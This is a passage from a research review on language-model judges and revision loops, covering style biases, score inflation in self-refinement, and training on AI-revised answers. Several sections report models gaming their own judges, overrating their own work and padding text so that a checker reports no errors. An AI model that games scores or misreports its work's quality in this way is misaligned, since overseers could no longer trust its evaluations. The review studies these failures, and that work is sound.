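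Cao and colleagues analyzed the judges' verdicts separately, using a regression to predict each judge's choices from the 87 attributes. They scaled the weights to an average size of 1. The weight for correctness of the final answer averaged 3.9 in size, while those for assertiveness, qualification, hedging and expressions of uncertainty were all around 0.6. These sizes ignore the direction of the effect, so a judge that rewards hedging and one that penalizes it count the same. The regression may also understate the influence of tone. If a confident tone makes a judge think an answer is correct, the effect appears in the weight for correctness. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in Wu and Aji's experiment, where it lowered accuracy ratings for bad grammar.

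Experiments on fixed text avoid this problem, but the existing ones don't isolate expressions of doubt. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 Turbo chose the answer with an affirmative tone 88.8 percent of the time, while ArmoRM chose it 28.5 percent. But an answer can be cheerfully affirmative and still express doubt about its facts. Ji and colleagues had ideas rewritten to express greater certainty, but they report the effect only in combination with other styles.

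A better test would use four versions of an answer, such as the right and the wrong price of a coat, each with and without "I think". If a judge raised the score by the same amount for leaving out "I think" whether or not the price was right, it would be rewarding tone. A judge that raised the score only when the price was right would be rewarding calibration, which readers need.

### Ornate prose

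In 2026 Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether GPT models reward literary-sounding language that means almost nothing. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* reports that he started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then produced increasingly far-fetched versions by adding bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10. The most extreme were close to gibberish, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

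Heilig tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and found that they consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also change how a model evaluated the argument, for better or worse. This resembles e-rater's high scores for BABEL essays, but unlike e-rater, these models can interpret ordinary prose. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to label some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that OpenAI had changed the model to recognize them. If so, repeating the test with the same phrases would understate the weakness.

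Heilig's versions change the meaning as well as the style, so they don't measure the value of ornament alone. They do show that a text can lose most of its meaning and still score higher for literary quality. *What is Good?* (2026) did the reverse, making literary texts plainer and having a DeepSeek model rate them again. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the scores only slightly. Damaging the sentence structure lowered them more than any other single change, and removing all the literary features together lowered them by 5.6 points. The model may have recognized some of the texts and rated them from memory, which would make the effect of vocabulary look smaller. The two results are compatible, since unusual words may raise a model's rating of a text with no other merits but add little to its rating of a good one.

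Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in Heilig's research, told AFP that he wasn't sure people are so different. He argued that almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots. Earlier experiments offer some support for this, such as the favorable ratings for Dr. Fox's empty lecture. A byline can also sway readers. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites a study in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet had written them rather than a computer program.

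Evidence about how people rate nonsense supports Shevlin's case less well. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers gave nonsense poems and modern poems by human authors similarly low ratings for making sense. So they noticed that the nonsense made little sense, and the scale did not measure literary quality. A fair comparison would have people rate Heilig's own sentences, but The Star's report mentions no such test. Shevlin agreed that the weakness matters where people provide little oversight, citing journals that use language models to review submissions.

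### Older and newer judges

Judges can agree on an answer's qualities but weigh them differently. In Cao and colleagues' study, two judges that chose different winners still agreed 85.9 percent of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. This figure counts only comparisons in which both judges were consistent when the order of the answers was swapped. Without that filter, judges agreed about attributes no more often than about winners, roughly 77 percent of the time for each. When judges chose different winners, they agreed much less about correctness than about most other attributes.

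The regression weights varied widely between judges. For Mistral-Small-24B, formatting had the largest positive weight of all 87 attributes when the researchers used the same attribute judgments for every judge. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while the newer Gemma-4-31B gave the most weight to following instructions.

The study also sets style against substance, using pairs from the RM-Bench benchmark in which the better answer is always plain and the worse one is more elaborate and has more formatting. The table shows how often eight of the judges chose the better answer. The last column gives their results on JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness but does not set style against substance in this way.

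| Judge | Year | RM-Bench, plain answer better | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2025 | 29.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2025 | 46.9% | 66.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 2025 | 61.5% | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 2025 | 67.8% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 80.1% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 81.5% | 88.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2026 | 83.6% | 93.5% |

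Newer judges generally did better. Gemma improved by almost 35 points on RM-Bench in one generation, but also by 21 points on JudgeBench. Some of the progress therefore probably comes from judges recognizing good answers better, which makes style less likely to determine their verdicts. In the linear model, this would be a stronger response to substance, which could happen without a fall in $b$.

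Ability doesn't fully explain the differences between judges. Mistral-Small-24B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B had nearly the same result on JudgeBench but were 38 points apart on RM-Bench. Mistral chose the decorated, worse answer about 70 percent of the time, far more than random errors would produce. The Mistral run used an additional system prompt, which may have contributed. Newer models don't always improve either, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did no better than the older DeepSeek model. None of the 21 judges came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the study can't show whether those companies' models have improved in the same way.

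Cao and colleagues also tried to correct the judges by learning new weights for the attributes from labeled examples. Average accuracy rose from 65 to 94 percent on the RM-Bench pairs, but by an average of 4 points on the other 16 datasets. The longer answer was the better one in only 4 percent of the RM-Bench pairs, so the new weights could raise accuracy there by favoring short, plain answers. On a dataset like Nectar, where the more verbose answer is usually labeled better, the same weights would often favor the wrong answer.

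## Revision loops without training

Unlike in a controlled test, the judge in a revision loop influences the texts it scores, because its comments determine how the next version will change. Researchers have run loops much like Self-Refine for many rounds with the models' parameters fixed, which shows how repeated revision changes a text before anyone trains on the result.

### Application essays over five rounds

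Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a judge inside such a loop with human raters. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model judged each essay, giving comments and scores from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote it. Both used the same rubric, which covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and the judge also gave an overall score. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original.

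The researchers also varied whether the author copy and the judge copy each saw one or three previous rounds, which made four settings. With 23 essays in each setting, this produced 92 series of drafts from GPT-3.5 and 92 from GPT-4.

The human raters were 23 native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching the humanities. Three of them scored each version, using the same rubric as the models. No rater saw two versions from the same series, so none could give an essay credit for having improved.

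GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The model scored its own rewrites much higher than people did, and in the last round the human ratings fell while the model's stayed high. Conventions was the only rubric category in which both sets of scores kept rising. In the others, human ratings stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few rounds. One round of editing may therefore have been useful, while the next four mostly raised the model's scores. GPT-4 also overrated its rewrites, but by less, and the human ratings of its later versions were rising.

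One series from GPT-3.5 shows which changes raised the scores. The original essay is about a student who walks to school through heavy rain and finds that most of the choral speaking team has skipped practice. The first rewrite changed the wording without adding any events, and the score for details rose from 5 to 8. The second changed "heavy rain" to "torrential rain" and added two general sentences about leadership, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third left the text unchanged, yet the judge lowered the score for details from 9 to 7, so its scores evidently also contained a good deal of random error.

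### The effect of a shared history

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score every version of its essays in a fresh conversation, with no record of earlier rounds. These scores stayed close to the human ratings.

A preference for polished prose does not easily explain this. In the linear model, a judge's score depends only on the text. The judge in the fresh conversation had the same parameters and rubric and scored the same text, so it should have given the same bonus for style. The extra points must have come from the earlier conversation. Perhaps a judge that can see its earlier advice gives credit for following it, whether or not the essay improved.

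The judge's memory of its own advice can't fully explain the gap between the judge and the human raters. If it did, what the author could see should not have mattered. The gap was clear when the author and judge, two copies of the same model, saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one copy saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that copies with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly rewards. They did not test this mechanism directly, and with 23 essays per setting, a moderate gap could easily fail to reach significance.

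The judge's agreement with people in fresh conversations doesn't rule out stylistic bias, because people may have overrated the polish too. But the result does suggest an easy precaution: starting a new conversation for every score. Reward models normally score answers without a conversation history, so this kind of inflation mainly affects pipelines that produce both the rewrites and the scores in one long exchange.

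### Mistranslated mice

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found inflated scores even though their models saw only the latest draft and feedback. They measured how far a model overrates its own work by

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\big),$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the model's score for its own output $i$, $\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]$ is the expected value of that score, and $\theta_i$ is the output's true quality. A positive value means that the model overrates itself on average.

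In their main experiment, a model translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian or Igbo, listed the errors in its translation and rewrote it. A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, to a minimum of −25. The model kept a rewrite only if it gave the rewrite a higher score than the translation it would replace. For most translations, the researchers estimated true quality with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference. They also had one graduate student score 50 Yoruba-to-English translations per model from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth.

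| Model | Its own average score | Human average score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 → −0.52 | −15.0 → −15.1 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 → −0.03 | −22.2 → −21.9 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 → −0.72 | −17.3 → −18.3 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

All three models came to rate their translations as almost perfect, while the human scores barely moved and BLEURT showed no real improvement. GPT-3.5's bias grew least because it had almost no room to raise its own score. Gemini's average scores imply a starting bias of about 8.4, not the published 9.62. One rater and 50 sentences are too little evidence to establish whether Gemini's translations got a point worse, but the gap between the models' scores and the human ones is much too large to be due to sampling.

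One of the Yoruba sentences is about 4-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first wrote, "At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes." This changed the mice to rats, turned their age in months into the number of animals, and reversed the course of the disease. Both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11, the equivalent of two major errors and a minor one. The first rewrite replaced "without diabetes" with "healthy" and "he added" with "he clarified". GPT-4 raised its score to −10, while the human score fell to −12. The second rewrite read, "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes," followed by "he elaborated". GPT-4 found no errors and scored it 0, while the human score returned to −11. Both rewrites kept all three mistakes, and the bias on this sentence rose from 0 to 2 to 11.

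Part of the rise in bias comes from keeping whichever version scores highest. Suppose rewriting never changes a translation's quality, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. After ten rewrites, the kept score is the highest of 11, which is on average about 1.6 standard deviations of the judge's error too high. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect when, instead of revising, they had a model pick the best of several translations by its own scores. The bias of LLaMA2-7B was 8.75 with a single translation and 20.9 when it picked from 32.

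The models also preferred their own wording, so selection doesn't explain all of the bias. The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase 100 translations from a separate system without trying to improve them. Bias rose for all three, mainly because the paraphrases were worse translations that the models rated as better. In the ten-round loop, an automatic measure of fluency and understandability also rose while accuracy stayed flat.

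### Loops with newer models

Newer models may stop revising when they have nothing left to improve. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers for ten rounds, with instructions to preserve every claim and number. With randomness in the output set to a minimum, the model changed about 6 percent of the text in the first round and 0.03 percent in the last. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten abstracts and chose the final one every time. The average score it gave for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 5 out of 5, and it gave full marks for technical fidelity throughout. Since the instructions ruled out changes of content, the gain could only be in the wording, and the experiment can't show whether the model would improve the substance if allowed to.

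The system in *AppliedScientist* (2026) revises research papers on the advice of an AI reviewer, and it can change their substance by searching the literature and running new experiments. The reviewer gave 30 original papers an average score of 5.37 and the best-scoring revision of each an average of 6.53. Scores from a second automated reviewer also rose, which *AppliedScientist* treats as a sign of real improvement. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the errors of current models are strongly correlated. Taking the best-scoring revision of each paper also favors lucky scores, as it did in the translation experiment.

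*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a smaller gain that has a similar problem. Model reviewers scored papers 0.30 to 0.36 points higher after revisions based on model-written reviews, but these were papers the reviewers had previously rejected. If some had been rejected because of an unluckily low score, they would tend to score higher the second time even without changes.

Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5, which is encouraging for current models. These newer results don't confirm that finding, because they compare automated scores with other automated scores. A rerun of the essay experiment would need blind human ratings of every round.

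### Failing to find the fault

A model may fail to notice a mistake that it could correct if told about it. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and GPT-4.1 judged which items an answer satisfied. Over five turns of revision without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told which items it had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained almost 80 points and reached 98.4 percent.

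The second result partly measures how well a model can follow a list, since the feedback revealed exactly what the grader would look for. GPT-4.1 produced the verdicts behind that feedback and also graded the revised answers, so a revision that fit one of its repeated mistakes would count as a success. Still, unguided revision gained so little that finding the faults must have been a large part of the difficulty.

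Stronger models find some kinds of fault by themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted problems in answers and asked a larger and a smaller model to improve them. The larger model fixed 86.3 percent of the problems without a description of what was wrong and 95.6 percent with one. The smaller model fixed 42.7 and 77.9 percent, respectively.

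A separate judge does not necessarily improve revision. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models up to nine rounds of comments from judges trained for the purpose, on tasks in mathematics, programming and instruction following. On none of the three kinds of task did any judge's comments lead to revisions that beat both the model's first answer and the judge's pick from ten separate attempts. When the judges chose among all the versions at the end, they most often picked the original.

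Zhou and colleagues then read more than 100 of the revisions. Some judges had given high scores to wrong answers because they were easy to follow, so nothing prompted the model to correct them. Others had criticized minor points of style in correct answers, and the rewrites sometimes made those answers wrong. A biased critic can do this damage in a pipeline, but the judges and models in the experiment date from 2024, and a critic trained on better data might do less harm. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes a judge of writing trained on preferences inferred from edits. A test with nine professional writers supported its judgments, but the judge's creators say that the prose it helped produce was still far from expert quality.

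### Feedback from a judge that lacks key material

Revision can also go wrong when a judge has no bias toward style but isn't given the material the answer was supposed to follow. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved a passage with a price per square foot, but it replied that its sources did not give enough information. A judge given only this careful, well-written reply flagged no error in three attempts, but did flag it once the researchers provided the retrieved passages.

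In the next experiment, two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, wrote answers and revised them after reading a report from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An automatic check, not the judge, scored the revisions against known requirements or answers. The table shows the percentage of answers correct before and after one round of revision. IFEval contains instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, HaluEval contains factual questions, and GSM8K contains arithmetic problems.

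| Feedback | IFEval requirements met | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without key material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Judge with key material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Exact report from the checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the judge without key material saw the answer but not the instruction. Its reports helped the models fix 90 requirements, about as many as when the researchers told them to revise without giving a report (98). But the models also broke 331 requirements they had already met, compared with 56 without a report. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else. In a three-round version with 300 answers, the share of requirements met fell each round, from 85 percent to 73, then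 71, then 68.

Hiding the whole instruction is extreme, so Kumar and colleagues also tried a milder condition. The judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and wording, as if a developer had put those in separate instructions. The judge's reports still lowered the result by 8 points. On HaluEval, the judge saw the question and lacked only the background text, a common situation in practice. The answers again scored lower after revision, but the decline was no clearer than when the models were just told to revise.

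In arithmetic, by contrast, Llama turned 69 of 265 correct solutions into incorrect ones when told to revise without being given a reason. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check whether it has met a word limit, but has no new information for checking a finished calculation, so it becomes less confident in a right answer. An experiment that compares answers revised with a judge's feedback only to first drafts would miss this effect, so it also needs a control group of answers revised without feedback.

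Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge changed some of these results. It also made answers worse on all three tasks when it lacked the key material, but with the material it improved them by 7 points on IFEval, 16 on HaluEval and 6 on GSM8K. A language model can therefore give good feedback, but this depends on both the model and the material it receives.

### Exact feedback from outside the model

Revision works better when the feedback correctly identifies the errors. Xu and colleagues repeated their translation loop with InstructScore, a model that compares each translation with the reference and reports the location, type and severity of each error. GPT-4's first rewrite of the sentence about the mice read "four mice without diabetes that were diabetic", and the human score rose from −11 to −2. The second rewrite restored the age of the mice and scored −1. InstructScore does not supply corrections,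 so GPT-4 was already able to produce a nearly correct translation. BLEURT scores also improved for all three models, but the loop needs a reference translation, so it is of little use for translating new text.

A good external check has three advantages over a judge's opinion: it gives the reviser new information, it isn't affected by tone, and it doesn't prompt changes to answers that are already correct. On IFEval, the checker's report led to changes in only 236 of 1,080 answers and broke 13 requirements. The same checker also scored the final answers, which explains some of its lead over the judges. Revising only the answers that an answer key marks wrong can't lower the percentage of correct answers.

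Running a program gives the same kind of evidence. A failed test shows the reviser an input on which the code gives the wrong result, even if the code looks well organized. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeated revision improved code. Zhou and colleagues used tests only to grade the final programs, and comments from judges that had not run the code did not reliably help.

The detail in the feedback matters too. On GSM8K and HaluEval, a fully informed Claude Haiku 4.5 that explained what to fix produced larger gains than the checker, which reported only that an answer was wrong. The reviser also has to use the feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models stopped improving before they reached the accuracy they should have, even when their feedback came from a model that knew the correct answers.

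Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested how well 19 models revise when there is no doubt about the quality of the feedback. The writing tasks had requirements such as an exact word count, particular words in certain positions, or a set number of sentences without forbidden words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to satisfy all the requirements at once. Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The strongest models can therefore use exact feedback almost perfectly, at least on tasks like these.

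Model size and the quality of first drafts did not fully explain the differences among the other models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8 percent, while the much larger Qwen3 32B averaged 56.0 percent. When several models revised the same Llama drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 76 percent of the time and GLM-4 9B only 13 percent. One Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when the program prompted it to add up to 20 words or cut up to 10.

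Depending on the type of task, 79 to 90 percent of failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. To test whether the conversation history was causing this repetition, Jiang and colleagues deleted it, leaving only the task, the latest draft and the current report. On the word-count task, this made Llama and GLM more likely to write something new, by 42 and 49 percentage points respectively, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22 and 8 percent. On other tasks, deleting the conversation sometimes made a model more likely to repeat itself. A fresh conversation may keep a judge from inflating its scores, but it doesn't reliably help a reviser that can't carry out the correction.

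A model can make the correction without improving the text. If its draft is 30 words short, it can add 30 words of padding, and the program will report no errors.

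## Training on rewritten answers

Unlike a revision loop, which improves or spoils one answer at a time, training on rewrites changes the model that writes the first draft, so the reviser's habits can show up in answers that nobody revises. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that train a model on rewrites and check its new answers against ground truth, although most of them changed several things at once.

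### Minimal revisions by GPT-4 Turbo

In 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). GPT-4 Turbo revised answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer the revisions. GPT-4 Turbo had to make each answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and copy everything that needed no correction. The researchers started with 32,000 prompts and discarded revisions that broke the required format or changed an answer's length too much, which left about 29,000 pairs of original and revised answers.

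In the Paris restaurant example, the user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama's draft contradicts itself, counting two Paris restaurants under "Specificity" and three, the correct number, under "Frequency". GPT-4 Turbo corrected the first count and deleted a pointless question at the end. It also added the compliment to the city's cuisine, a remark on the prominence of Paris in the table, another on the city's significance, and a last sentence that repeats the conclusion. Both versions call the example "Highly Relevant", so the correction does not affect the verdict. The label "preferred" applies to everything GPT-4 Turbo added, although most of it is filler.

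To see what revision contributed, the researchers built three comparison datasets from the same prompts:

- GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two answers by Llama, using the same three criteria.
- The pairs came from an existing dataset of judged answers by other models. Models weaker than Llama had written about 80 percent of the preferred answers.
- GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer from scratch, and the researchers marked it as preferred to Llama's.

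They trained Llama on each dataset with five methods. These included DPO, plain fine-tuning on the preferred answer alone, and two new methods, APO-zero and APO-down. APO-zero addresses the weakness in DPO that lets the loss fall while both answers become less probable. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = \sigma(r_l) - \sigma(r_w), \qquad r = \beta \log g(y),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the values of $r$ for the preferred and rejected answers, and $g(y)$ is the same ratio as in the DPO loss. Suppose one run ends with $r_w = 1$ and $r_l = -1$, and another with $r_w = -1$ and $r_l = -3$. The gap is 2 in both, so the DPO loss is 0.13 in both. The APO-zero loss is −0.46 in the first run and −0.22 in the second, so this method favors the run in which the preferred answer became more probable. APO-down instead lowers the probability of both answers, and of the rejected one more. It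 suits data whose preferred answers are worse than what the model already writes.

### Gains and losses on known answers

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers from 16 older benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo checked whether each response matched the known answer. Before training, Llama scored 41.45 percent on the June 2024 version of the test and 40.5 percent on the August version, which has different questions. Each training run produced 18 checkpoints, or saved copies of the model. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, and the change in average answer length on a separate set of open-ended prompts.

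| Preferred answers | Training method | Best checkpoint, June | Average checkpoint, June | Average checkpoint, August | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revisions | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +4.39 | +520 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revisions | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +2.77 | +966 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revisions | Plain fine-tuning | +0.65 | −0.91 | +0.92 | +6,108 |
| Llama's, picked by the judge | APO-down | +3.65 | +1.60 | +3.06 | +386 |
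| Llama's, picked by the judge | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +2.71 | +341 |
| Other models' | APO-down | +2.70 | +0.64 | +3.52 | −203 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own | Plain fine-tuning | +2.45 | +0.49 | +2.73 | +1,883 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −4.40 | +597 |

The gain of 7.65 points closed 45 percent of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo, but it overstates the method's benefit because the researchers picked the best checkpoint by its score on the test itself. The scores of the run's 18 checkpoints had a standard deviation of 1.98 points. If the differences between them were pure chance and normally distributed, the best of 18 would on average score 3.6 points above the mean, or 6.5 points above the untrained model. Luck could therefore account for most of the difference between the average gain of 2.93 points and the best gain of 7.65. The average understates the benefit, since it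 includes early checkpoints that had barely begun to learn. Choosing a checkpoint on the June questions and reporting its score on the August ones would have avoided both problems.

Revision still has the higher average when each dataset is paired with its best method. Revisions with APO-zero beat Llama's own judge-picked answers with APO-down by 1.3 points on both versions of the test. With DPO, however, revisions did worse than judge-picked answers on the June questions and about the same on the August ones. The average score of the same DPO checkpoints trained on revisions also differs by almost 4.5 points between the two versions, so a difference of a point or two is not strong evidence. A few of the published figures also look wrong. For instance, the June results for plain fine-tuning are identical for revisions and for Llama's judge-picked answers, down to the standard deviation.

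It is also unclear what the best checkpoint learned. About 4 points of its 7.65-point improvement came from trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3 to 49.2 percent. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.7 to 39.0 percent. The revisions probably did not teach Llama the answers to that many trivia questions. Training on Llama's own judge-picked answers, which contain no facts from outside the model, also raised trivia accuracy, to 42.4 percent. Much of the improvement may therefore come from Llama learning to use what it already knew better when answering, or from longer answers that are more likely to include the expected name.

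The ranking of the datasets also depended on the test. On an open-ended benchmark scored by an LLM judge and corrected for length, training on judge-picked answers raised scores by up to 7.6 points, while training on revisions raised them by up to 5.1.

### Answers that run on

Answers grew longer in most runs that used revisions, even though the researchers had discarded revisions that changed the length a lot. The revisions may not have caused this growth, since with APO-zero, answers grew by 484 characters after training on Llama's own judge-picked answers, compared with 520 after training on revisions.

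The extra 6,108 characters after plain fine-tuning, roughly a thousand words, seem more likely to reflect a failure to stop than a learned preference for detail. The researchers cut off training answers at 512 tokens, so any longer answer would have lost its ending, including the marker for where to stop. A model trained on many such answers might learn to keep writing.

Results from the other datasets show that truncation is an incomplete explanation. Plain fine-tuning on Llama's judge-picked answers added only 156 characters with the same cutoff, while fine-tuning on the other models' answers added 12,669. Llama may have kept stopping as before because it learned little from its own answers, but that would not explain why GPT-4 Turbo's complete answers added fewer characters than its revisions did. Knowing the share of truncated answers in each dataset would help settle the question, as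 would a run with a higher limit. Until then, the figure is poor evidence that training on revised answers makes a model pad its own.

### Why unrevised answers did worse

Using DPO to train Llama to prefer GPT-4 Turbo's complete answers over its own lowered Llama's score by 6.94 points on the June questions, even though GPT-4 Turbo was the better model. The answers themselves were not the problem, since plain fine-tuning on them raised the average score slightly.

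D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the harm to the number of differences within each pair. A revision and its draft shared 43 percent of their combined vocabulary, compared with 24 percent for a fresh answer and Llama's answer. Independently written answers differ in wording, order, layout and choice of examples as well as in accuracy, and a model trained with DPO or a similar method can learn any of these differences. In a minimal revision, a larger share of the differences are corrections.

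This explanation fits the results, and the comparison controls for the strength of the model that wrote the preferred answers. But a minimal revision keeps Llama's layout and vocabulary as well as its correct claims, so the experiment can't show which differences caused the harm. The Paris example also shows that even a reviser told to change little may add decoration.

### Removing harmful content

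Before training on their assistant's revised answers, Bai and colleagues measured how the answers changed over four rounds of revision. They had no answer key for harmlessness, so they scored the answers with three 52-billion-parameter reward models, trained on human preferences for helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with every round, but the helpfulness scores fell.

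Part of that fall is inevitable, because a refusal is less helpful to someone who wants to break into a neighbor's wifi. The researchers warn that high scores from these models are less reliable, so the steady rise in harmlessness is less informative than it looks. In the samples they read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, but the benefit of later revisions was harder to see. Pan and colleagues' human raters found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5's application essays, which improved in the first round and then mostly stopped improving.

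Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them hardly changed the harmlessness scores of the largest models. Most of the improvement evidently came from the instruction to remove harmful content.

Crowdworkers rated the model trained on the revisions as more helpful and more harmless than the pre-trained model it started from. They rated it as more harmless but less helpful than the assistant trained only to be helpful. These ratings are better evidence than the reward models' scores because people judged the trained model's own answers. They are also evidence of a change in substance, since refusing to help with a break-in changes more than an answer's tone. The reviser could recognize this kind of harm once prompted, unlike many factual errors.

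Tan and colleagues tried something similar during pre-training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite unsafe passages and copy safe ones unchanged. For a safe passage, the model earned a reward of 1 only if its output matched the original exactly. For an unsafe one, the reward was the average of a judge's scores for safety and quality. By the end of training, the model's versions of safe passages overlapped with the originals by about 98 percent, so it could have imposed little of its own style on them.

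They then trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. Training on passages the reviser had changed only for safety, instead of on the originals, raised the model's average safety score from 85.2 to 96.7, as judged by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Overall quality barely improved. The model's continuations of ordinary text beat those of a standard Llama model 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent without rewrites.

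A high safety score doesn't mean that a text is good. In a related run, the researchers trained a model on its own continuations without a judge, and it ended up producing meaningless but safe strings of words and symbols. Larger gains in quality required a judge to select among the candidates. In one run with a judge and no rewrites, GPT-OSS-120B both chose the training examples and graded the result. The win rate rose from 50 to 86.3 percent, while the average on eight benchmarks with known answers rose only from 47.6 to 50.8 percent.

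### Copying style without the facts

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, studied a simpler form of training on a stronger model's text, in which no one revised a draft. They collected conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online, added other public examples of its answers, and fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses.

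The imitation models quickly learned to copy ChatGPT's style. The table compares a LLaMA model before and after training on 150 million tokens. The last column gives the result for a second ChatGPT answer, as a rough upper limit.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | Before training | After training | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
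| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends. But the imitators did not become more accurate on tests of general knowledge, programming or factual recall, and sometimes became less accurate. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20 to 15 percent on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. One imitator's answer to a technical question had an introduction, a list and a summary like ChatGPT's, but its explanation was completely wrong.

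Training on narrower data worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers. Fine-tuning the same model on these raised its accuracy to 27 percent, close to ChatGPT's 31 percent. They conclude that imitation can transfer a specific skill but not a stronger model's general knowledge.

Answer format may explain part of both results. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected text, which is usually a few words long. Conversational training data would encourage answers that fail this test, and the 6,000 short answers would encourage the right form. The models are also very old. Even so, human raters and an LLM judge both saw a large improvement in this experiment that tests with known answers did not confirm.

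### Rewriting the format of solutions

Training on reformatted answers can also make a model more accurate. In *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), researchers specified formats for 46 types of task and told GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite answers to fit them without changing the meaning or information. The format for mathematics was a short analysis, a numbered solution, an explanation, and a final result. The researchers then fine-tuned two open models on either the original or the rewritten solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K, and tested them on new problems. They counted an answer as correct if its last number matched the known one.

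A control group learned from solutions to which GPT-3.5 Turbo had added step-by-step explanations, but without the prescribed format.

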